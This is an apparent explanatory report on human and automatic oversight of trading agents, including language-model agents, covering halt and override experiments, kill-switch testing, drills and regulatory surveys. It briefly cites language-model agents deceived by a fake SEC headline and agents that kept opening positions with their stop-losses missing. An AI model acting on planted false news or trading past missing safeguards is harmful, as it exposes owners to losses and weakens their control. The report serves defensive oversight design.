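Participants halted robots often, with 9.4 halts per period against 11.2 launches, or 84%. (Asparouhova and colleagues give a figure of about a third because they divide halts by the number of orders the robots sent.) In one market, participants launched 35 robots in the first period, though only about five were running at any moment, and the researchers attribute that period's wild prices to the constant switching. An owner who turns an agent off and on every few minutes probably won't move the market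 for a real stock, but will pay trading costs for an agent that never completes its plan.

People who used robots did not earn more on average. Among robot users, those who launched more robots earned slightly more, while those who left a larger share of their orders to the robots earned less. This suggests that combining robots with manual trading works best, but the regression explains only about 9% of the differences in earnings, and skilful traders may simply be better at both. The power to halt could not have made everyone richer, because participants traded with one another and, apart from the luck of the dividends, any gain came from someone else's loss.

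The robots in the experiment always did what their owners had set them to do, so a participant who halted one had usually changed their mind about the price. The experiment therefore tests how well people second-guess a working robot, which is a different skill from recognising a broken one.

### Overruling an algorithm that trades better

In an experiment reported in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023), the algorithm outperformed the people. For three weeks, 409 participants, mostly students at the University of Pisa, traded three imaginary stocks three times a day. Each stock was in either a good state, with a 70% chance of rising in each round, or a bad state, with a 30% chance. A stock had an 80% chance of staying in the same state from one round to the next, so prices tended to trend, and the best strategy was usually to keep a stock that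 had just risen and sell one that had just fallen.

People often sell winners early and hold on to losers, a habit economists call the disposition effect. In one experiment, participants traded by themselves for one week and with an algorithm for another, in random order, then chose whether to use it in the third week. The algorithm took over every second round. An active version calculated the chance that each stock was in its good state and traded accordingly, while a passive version left the holdings alone. Half the participants could override the algorithm's decisions.

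Gaudeul and Giannetti scored the trading from −1 (always the wrong decision) to +1 (always the best one). The third column below gives the score for people who had the algorithm in the first week. The last column is a rough estimate of the average score for everyone offered the algorithm, assuming that those who turned it down traded like people who had never used one.

| Algorithm | Overrides | Score with it | Chose it in week 3 | Average over everyone offered it |
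|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Not allowed | 0.55 | 40% | 0.23 |
| Active | Allowed | 0.32 | 43% | 0.15 |
| Passive | Not allowed | 0.13 | 27% | 0.05 |
| Passive | Allowed | 0.17 | 37% | 0.07 |
| None | – | 0.02 | – | – |

Letting participants override the active algorithm removed about 44% of the improvement it would otherwise have brought. They overrode 21.9% of its decisions but only 12.0% of the passive algorithm's. Someone trading well would have overridden the passive algorithm more often and the active one never. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors*, Gaudeul and Giannetti (2021) estimated the harm from overrides at 0.065 on a separate scale for the disposition effect. That figure averages the two algorithms, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from overriding the active one.

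The usual argument for allowing overrides is that people won't use an algorithm they can't control. There is some evidence for this. Among participants who had used an algorithm in the second week, and so remembered it well, 32% kept the passive one if they could override it and 19% if they couldn't. For the active algorithm, the figures were 50% and 41%. But the few extra users of the active algorithm didn't make up for much worse decisions (last column of the table). Allowing overrides gave slightly better results overall for the passive algorithm, which had less performance to lose.

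It is easy to see why people misjudged the active algorithm. Its decisions turned out right only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for doing nothing. To be reasonably confident that such a small edge isn't luck, someone would need to see about:

(1.96 × 0.5 ÷ 0.048)² ≈ 417 independent decisions

A participant saw around 30 in one week, so even careful observation would have taken about 14 weeks. Participants went by recent results instead. Among those with the worst luck when trading alone, 46% chose the algorithm, compared with 31% of those with the best luck. Participants most prone to the disposition effect had the most to gain from the algorithm but were among the least likely to choose it.

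An owner who stops an agent after three losing trades may be making a mistake. A better reason to intervene is that the agent did something it should never do, such as trading a stock outside its approved list or sending the same order twice. The owner can learn more from one such event than from a month of profits and losses.

The experiment favored the algorithm because the researchers wrote the rules by which prices moved and built the active algorithm to match them. Overriding it was therefore a mistake on average. No language-model agent has that advantage in a real market. If the agent has no skill at predicting prices, overriding it at random costs only the spread and fees. The participants also had very little money at stake and no training or professional duty. In research that Gaudeul and Giannetti review, professional investors show a weaker disposition effect than households,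 so professionals might do less damage with the same power to override.

### A reminder compared with an automatic sale

*The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect* (Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy, 2017) reports the laboratory experiment that comes closest to comparing an alert with an automatic stop. One group of investors could set limits in advance, for both losses and gains, at which the system would sell their assets for them. Another group only got a reminder of their selling plan when the price hit a limit, and had to sell by hand.

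The automatic orders significantly reduced the disposition effect, but the reminders did not. In a 2015 draft of the study, Fischbacher and colleagues attribute the improvement to investors selling more of their losing positions. The share of winning positions they sold was about the same with or without the automatic orders. It seems that people can calmly decide to sell at a loss in the future but find it much harder when the moment comes, even if reminded of their plan.

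The owner who receives a warning at a $20,000 loss is in much the same position as the reminded investors. Both have a plan and get a message when it is time to act on it, but they can still choose to wait. This supports the escalation procedure's rule that the agent halts after 12 minutes unless the owner explicitly orders it to continue. It would be even safer to let the owner decide only once, in advance.

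The study is good evidence that automatic orders make people carry out their plans. But selling more losing positions doesn't necessarily earn them more, as the tests of tight stops on past prices showed, and how good a plan is depends on where they set the limit.

### What approval rates conceal

None of these experiments asked people to review proposals from a language-model agent. The student robots and the Pisa algorithm gave no written arguments for particular trades, whereas a language model can supply a fluent argument for any trade it proposes. This might help a reviewer, who could notice that the agent had relied on an old price or a doubtful headline. It might also make bad proposals easier to approve. The experiments can't settle which effect is larger, but it is possible to work out how good a reviewer has to be:

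value of one review = b × c × L − (1 − b) × f × G − t

Here b is the share of proposals that are bad, c is the share of bad ones the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from a bad one that gets through. On the cost side, f is the share of good proposals the reviewer wrongly rejects, G is the profit on a good one, and t is the cost of the reviewer's time.

Suppose one proposal in 200 is bad and would lose $2,000, while a good one earns $20. A careful reviewer takes 45 seconds, which costs 75 cents at $60 an hour. If the reviewer catches 60% of the bad proposals and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, each review gains the firm about $4.26 on average. A hurried reviewer who takes five seconds and rejects 5% of all proposals roughly at random loses the firm about 58 cents per review.

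The careful reviewer approves 94.7% of proposals and the hurried one 95.0%, so a manager who looked only at approval rates couldn't tell them apart. Time per review helps distinguish them, but a reviewer can leave a proposal on the screen for 45 seconds without reading it. The manager needs to know c, the share of bad proposals each reviewer catches, and the firm can estimate it only if it knows which proposals were bad.

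The result also depends on how much a bad proposal loses. The outside limits stop many of the worst orders before they reach the reviewer. If the worst remaining mistake loses $200 instead of $2,000, even the careful reviewer loses the firm about $1.15 per review. Good automatic limits therefore reduce the value of having a reviewer check every order.

### Where people do better than rules

The best case for human judgement is that a person can check sources the agent doesn't use. If two price feeds disagree, an automatic rule can stop the agent but can't always tell which feed is right. A person can check the exchange's website or phone the broker. This check helps only if it uses a different source. In the Citigroup incident, one missing feed misled the trader and also disabled the warning that should have corrected the mistake. The owner should write down in advance which separate source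 to use.

Human override can also help when an agent trades on news. A fake SEC headline fooled DeepSeek and Gemini, but a person could have checked it on the SEC's own site in a couple of minutes while a halt kept the agent from trading. People believe hoaxes too, as they did with Emulex, so the person on duty should be told to find the original announcement. Asking them whether the headline looks genuine invites the same error the models made.

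People can also notice faults that no rule covers. In Barton and colleagues' fleet, a person comparing the list of positions with the list of open stop orders would have found the 24 positions without a stop, even without knowing about the quota that caused the gap. Once someone has found such a fault, a programmer can write a rule for it, so people are most useful the first time a fault occurs. Much of the value of an override to stop comes from these rules.

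Experiments offer a little support for human trading in a crisis. Asparouhova and colleagues found that, in the student markets, trades involving a manual order had about 65% lower odds of being part of a sudden crash. But small manual orders that accepted someone else's price were associated with a higher likelihood of sudden surges. These are only associations, and people may have placed more manual orders at calmer moments. The finding does agree with the evidence on human traders from the Swiss franc's jump in 2015.

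### How far to trust a person who says the agent is fine

Suppose the example account's loss limit stops a sound agent three times a year because the market has fallen, and stops a faulty one once every two years. Over ten years, that is 30 stops of a sound agent and five of a faulty one, or 35 in total. The owner reads the logs after each stop and judges correctly four times in five. The owner therefore clears a sound agent 24 times and a faulty one once, so an agent the owner has cleared has a 4% chance of being faulty.

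However, based on the earlier figures for this account, the acceptable risk of restarting is about 0.35%. To stay within that limit, the owner could miss no more than about one fault in 50, even if they never kept a sound agent switched off. Few people could promise that accuracy after half an hour reading the logs of a language-model agent.

Restarting with a small position cap makes the owner's judgement good enough. At a tenth of its normal size, a sound agent earns about $5 an hour more than cash would, and an agent that falls back into the loop loses about $20 before the order-rate limit stops it. Over the first hour the restart breaks even at:

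5 ÷ (5 + 20) = 20% chance of a fault

The owner's 4% is comfortably below that, but the calculation covers only faults that an outside limit catches quickly. An agent that has started making slow, plausible, bad trades could pass its first hour without trouble.

The type of rule that stopped the agent matters even more. A working agent almost never reaches the order-rate limit, so suppose that limit stops a sound agent once in ten years and a faulty one five times. The same owner would clear the sound agent 80% of the time and the faulty one 20% of the time. About 56% of the agents the owner cleared would be faulty. After such a stop, an owner who finds nothing wrong in the logs has reason to keep looking, and the agent should stay halted until someone can explain the extra orders.

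## Testing whether the safeguards work

The example owner's 17-minute response time and 80% accuracy in judging halted agents are assumptions. Four kinds of test can replace them with measurements, and the first two risk no money.

| Test | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Replay past crashes and quiet months | Largest loss, exposure left after the halt, false halts per month |
| Inject faults into a copy of the system | Time until no order is open, exposure left over |
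| Run unannounced drills | Share of alerts answered in time, quality of the decisions |
| Press the kill switch in a small live account | Time until the broker's record shows no open order |

The owner should also compare every real override with what would have happened without it.

### Replaying past crashes

A replay feeds recorded prices to the agent and its limits, and a simulated exchange fills the orders. On 6 May 2010 the E-Mini contract fell more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. If the example account's stock fell 5% at a steady pace over the same time, its 12,000 shares would lose $30,000, and the warning at $20,000 would come only 89 seconds before the hard limit. A person needs about 12 minutes to act on a warning (the 17-minute response time minus five minutes for detection), so this replay tests only the automatic halt.

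The simulated exchange has to fill orders realistically. In a replay of the Swiss franc's jump, a badly written program would fill the hypothetical customer's stop at 1.1990, even though the first buyer offered only 1.05. The program should fill a sale only against offers to buy that existed at that moment. Recorded prices still don't change in response to the agent's own orders, so studying hundreds of agents selling together requires a simulated market like the one Wang and Saxena built.

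A language model may also have learned about the crash in training, as Gemini seemed to have learned about the 2013 hoax. Changing names and dates helps, but the owner can avoid the problem by testing the limits with a scripted agent that misbehaves on purpose, for example by buying more each time the price falls. The limits should stop that agent, and the result doesn't depend on what a model learned in training.

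Replaying ordinary months shows how often the limits halt an agent that is working properly. Suppose a replay of 24 such months produces six false halts, or 0.25 a month. If the halts are independent, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.09 to 0.54 a month. The earlier estimates for this account were about 0.25 a month with normally distributed price changes and 0.5 with fat tails. Both fall within the interval, so the owner can't tell from two years of data which is closer.

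### Injecting faults

The tester should inject faults into a copy of the system that cannot reach the market, so that test data can't be used to generate live quotes, as it was at Knight Capital in 2011.

**Stale prices.** The tester freezes one price feed at $50 while the other keeps moving. The system should warn after 30 seconds and halt the agent after two minutes. The tester then repeats the test with a new timestamp on each frozen price, so that it looks fresh. Only the comparison between the two feeds can catch this fault, and the stock has to move about $1 before the gap reaches the 2% hard level. By then a 12,000-share position may have lost $12,000. The test should also include blank, zero and negative prices, because Citigroup's system replaced a missing price with −1.

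An agent may send an order twice if it never receives the broker's confirmation. To test this, the tester can hide the confirmation of a 2,000-share purchase and see what the agent does. If the account held 9,000 shares beforehand, the position cap blocks a second order, which would take the total to 13,000. If it held 5,000, both orders fit under the cap, and the checking program can reject the copy only if the agent reuses the original order number when it resends.

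To test a lost connection, the tester cuts the link to the simulated broker while an order is open, then triggers a halt. The cancellation can't get through, so the order stays live until the link returns or someone phones the broker. The tester should time the halt until the broker's record shows no open order, because the owner's screen may show "cancelled" as soon as the request is sent. Any part of the order that fills in the meantime counts as remaining exposure.

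The tester should also switch off the limits, because Barton and colleagues' agents kept opening positions when their stop-losses were missing. The checking program passes if it blocks new orders after two missed signals from the monitor, which takes about a minute.

A halt that works in quiet trading may still be slow when message traffic is heavy. If a connection handles 100 messages a second and 6,000 are waiting, a cancellation at the back of the queue waits a minute to be sent. RTS 6, as published in the FCA Handbook, requires firms to test their systems and controls once a year at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. These tests must not affect live trading.

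### Drills with the people on duty

A drill sends a real alert to the owner's phone about a fault in a simulated copy of the account. The owner and the deputy know that drills happen, but a program picks the times at random from the agent's trading hours. They have to treat every alert as real until the agent has stopped, because someone who expects a drill may ignore a genuine fault. The limits on the real account stay on during the drill.

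In this hypothetical record, the simulated account starts each drill with 8,000 shares worth $50 each. The automatic part passes if no order is open three minutes after the fault begins. The human part passes if, within 30 minutes of the halt, the owner decides whether to keep the shares.

| Drill | Time until no order was open | Shares left | Owner's decision | Automatic part | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
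| Repeated purchases, Tuesday 10:15 | 52 seconds | 10,000 | 9 minutes | Pass | Pass |
| Frozen price, Thursday 14:20 | 2 minutes 1 second | 8,000 | 22 minutes | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated purchases, Friday 12:40 | 51 seconds | 10,000 | 47 minutes | Pass | Fail |
| Lost connection, Monday 11:05 | 6 minutes 30 seconds | 9,000 | 12 minutes | Fail | Pass |

On Friday, the faulty agent bought 200 shares every five seconds. The order-rate limit blocked its eleventh order after 50 seconds, and the halt took effect a second later, so a record of only the time to halt would have shown a pass. But the owner's phone was on silent, and the system had an old number for the deputy. For 47 minutes the account held $500,000 of stock, including $100,000 that nobody had chosen to buy. With 2% daily volatility, the 17 minutes beyond the deadline add a typical gain or loss of about $2,100.

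The owner can correct the phone numbers in a few minutes but should repeat the drill at another awkward hour to see whether the change worked. In an account with borrowed money, the same lack of response could have led to a forced sale, so a drill on that account should also confirm that its preset partial sale works.

Monday's drill failed in the opposite way. The system blocked new orders, but a buy order for 1,000 shares was still open at the broker and filled before the owner could cancel it by phone. The owner responded well, but a phone call is too slow to rely on for this fault.

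Drills can also measure how well people judge proposals and restart decisions. A firm can mix known bad proposals with real ones and count how many a reviewer catches, provided the order check blocks the planted ones even if the reviewer approves them. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 has a catch rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. For restart decisions, some drills should show the owner a sound agent that stopped because the market fell, since an owner who always says "faulty" would otherwise get a perfect score.

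### Pressing the kill switch in a live account

The consultant Sumeet Chabria says in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* that "a kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control." A simulation may use a different login, network or version of the broker's software, and any of these differences can hide a fault.

The test needs very little money. The owner could put $2,000 in a separate account, buy ten shares at $50, and set a protective stop-loss order at $47.50. The agent then places several limit orders to buy one share each at $45, which are unlikely to fill. The owner presses the kill switch and times how long the broker's record takes to show only the protective order. The agent then tries to place another order, and the attempt should fail.

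A useful test is to press the switch while the model is making a decision. This will show whether the stop has to wait for the model, which could take several minutes with a design like TradingAgents. The deputy should also try the switch from their own login, and someone should time a call to the broker's emergency number. The owner should record failed attempts as well as the final time, because Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the basket.

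Sultan Meghji, another consultant quoted by American Banker, warns that abruptly turning off an AI system mid-task can itself cause an incident. He favours graduated controls that slow or restrict the system before a full stop. The example account's reduced limits are one such control, so the live test should also confirm that they block purchases and still allow small sales.

A ten-share test mainly shows that the button is connected, the login works and the broker carries out the command. The owner should repeat it whenever the button, login or broker changes. The test gives little evidence of whether the system can sell 12,000 shares, or cancel thousands of orders during a crash.

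### Scoring each override

After a human overrides the agent and stops it, a simulated copy can continue trading from the same position. The owner then compares the real and simulated results at a time chosen in advance, such as the close of trading.

Suppose the owner halts the agent when it holds 6,000 shares. The simulated copy buys another 6,000 at an average of $49.60, and the stock closes at $49, so the override saved $3,600. If the copy had paid $50.40 and the stock had closed at $51, the same decision would have cost $3,600. The owner may have had the same information in both cases.

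This makes profits a slow way to judge overrides. If the two versions typically differ by $300,000 of stock with 2% daily volatility, the difference in their results has a standard deviation of about $6,000 a day. To detect an average benefit of $500 per override, the owner would need about:

(1.96 × 6,000 ÷ 500)² ≈ 550 overrides

Stopping a loop that loses $240 a minute is the right decision even if the stock later rises, so the log should record whether the agent was faulty separately from what the stock did afterward. An override that lets the agent continue is easier to assess, because its results can be compared with a halted account, which would just have kept its positions.

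Running the simulated copy several times gives a fairer comparison, since a language model may make different decisions from the same starting point.

### How little a run of successes proves

If a safeguard fails in 5% of cases, it still has a 4.6% chance of getting through 60 independent drills without a failure (0.95⁶⁰). Sixty clean drills therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. For any number of drills n without a failure:

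highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large

| Drills without a failure | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A single failure in 60 drills raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 7.7%. In the record above, the owner answered three of four alerts in time, which is compatible with a true response rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

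A 5% failure rate matters even if real faults are rare. If a fault occurs every two years, the safeguard has about a 23% chance of failing at least once in ten years. The standard worked out earlier for restarting at full size allows the owner to miss no more than one fault in 50. To show that they meet it, the owner would have to judge 149 faulty agents in a row correctly, which would take almost three years at one drill a week.

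The calculation is also valid only if the drills are independent and resemble real faults. Pressing the same button 60 times in one morning tests one login on one network with one alert person. An automated test that always runs the same code on the same data will pass every time or fail every time, so repeating it adds no information. Varying the hour, the fault and the person on duty gives more information, though even varied drills include only faults that somebody thought of.

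### What the FCA found at ten trading firms

Outside evidence on how well firms test their controls is limited. The most useful source is the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025), which covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The regulator read their self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents, then requested data and met firms to look at particular areas more closely.

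The duties behind the review are in RTS 6. Before an algorithm goes live, a firm must test that it behaves as intended, that it works in stressed markets, and that the firm can switch it off where necessary. The firm must do this testing away from its live systems and set limits in advance on the algorithm's orders, positions and number of trading venues. Every year, the risk management function writes a validation report. Internal audit checks the report, if the firm has an internal audit function, and senior management approves it. The firm must also test its business continuity arrangements every year, including its plans for shutting an algorithm down.

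Firms' self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018, but some still left out parts of RTS 6. Most firms kept a complete inventory of their algorithms, but some inventories did not name the people approved to operate each algorithm, which would slow the response in an emergency. Compliance staff at some firms lacked the technical knowledge to challenge how the algorithms behaved.

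Some firms simulated invented crises, some replayed historical ones, and others did both. The best firms quickly added new market shocks to their tests. Others ran unsophisticated simulations or seemed to consider too few scenarios. Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' testing, and some did not understand well how those algorithms had been developed. Anyone who builds an agent on another company's language model has much the same problem.

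The firms did better at deployment. They introduced algorithms slowly, and good practice included small pilot trades that staff examined closely. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and many placed them on an internal server so that an order breaching a limit could not leave the firm. But some had not documented who was responsible for these controls. Lewis, writing for the law firm Reed Smith, advises firms to make sure compliance staff can see the thresholds, overrides and breaches.

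These findings mostly concern whether firms had sensible procedures and followed them. The FCA published no response times, drill results, false-halt rates or estimates of prevented losses, and it did not mention kill switches in its findings. A firm could have done well in this review even if it took 17 minutes to stop a runaway algorithm.

The follow-up was also small. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom-of-information request, that two firms had to give attestations, which are formal confirmations meant to ensure progress. As of September 2025, it had made no further data requests since completing the review.

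### How many banks have a kill switch

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals which one of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. Kill-switch protocols got 34.35% of the answers and regulatory reporting 37.83%. Their sum is the source of the widely repeated claim that 72% of US banks lack kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures, although the survey did not ask whether banks had either.

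Someone at a bank with a good kill switch could choose that answer if the other three areas were even better, and someone at a bank without one could choose reporting. The survey also counted individual respondents, so several answers may have come from the same bank.

Wolters Kluwer's own press release (2026) changed the meaning by describing the 34.35% of respondents as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The American Banker headline then described the combined 72% as banks that lack kill switches and failure reporting, and Wang and Saxena repeated a similar claim in their study of trading agents.

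A later survey, reported in IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), comes closer to counting kill switches. FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. Of these, 42% lacked defined kill switches for AI models that cross preset boundaries, and only 19% had real-time monitoring for drift, a gradual change in a model's behaviour. SAS and Microsoft sell AI products to banks, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. The survey also concerned credit and risk decisions, where a faulty model may cause damage over months.

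About two in five is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of banks without a defined kill switch, but not of the share of trading agents without one. Neither survey's published results show how many of the existing switches had been tested.

### Why so little evidence is public

Knight and Citigroup became public cases because their controls failed badly enough for regulators to act. A firm that stops a looping agent after 50 seconds and a $200 loss has no reason to announce it, and may not want customers to know the agent malfunctioned.

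Published incidents can show how safeguards fail, but not what share of serious faults they miss, because the public rarely hears about the faults that safeguards stop. Suppose firms had 1,000 serious faults and their safeguards stopped 950 of them early. The public would hear about at most 50 failures. If the safeguards had stopped only 500, the public would hear about more failures, but nobody outside the firms could work out the success rate without knowing the total number of faults.

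The Citigroup notices are a partial exception. They include the value of the orders that hard limits blocked, $248 billion, because investigators had to account for the whole basket. If the limits had blocked all of it, there would probably have been no notices.

Companies that sell or run trading agents have an incentive to withhold bad results. *The Control Layer*, which comes from one such company, discloses the days when that company's stop-losses were off, but a company with worse results could publish nothing.

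There are also few live cases to study. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to carry out high-impact actions such as executing trades, even counting planned deployments. The survey had 196 respondents, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that its results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

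According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Near-miss reports could capture some of the cases where safeguards worked, which firms now keep private. To estimate a success rate, though, researchers would also need to know how many faults occurred, including small ones that an automatic halt ended before anyone noticed, and how firms found them.
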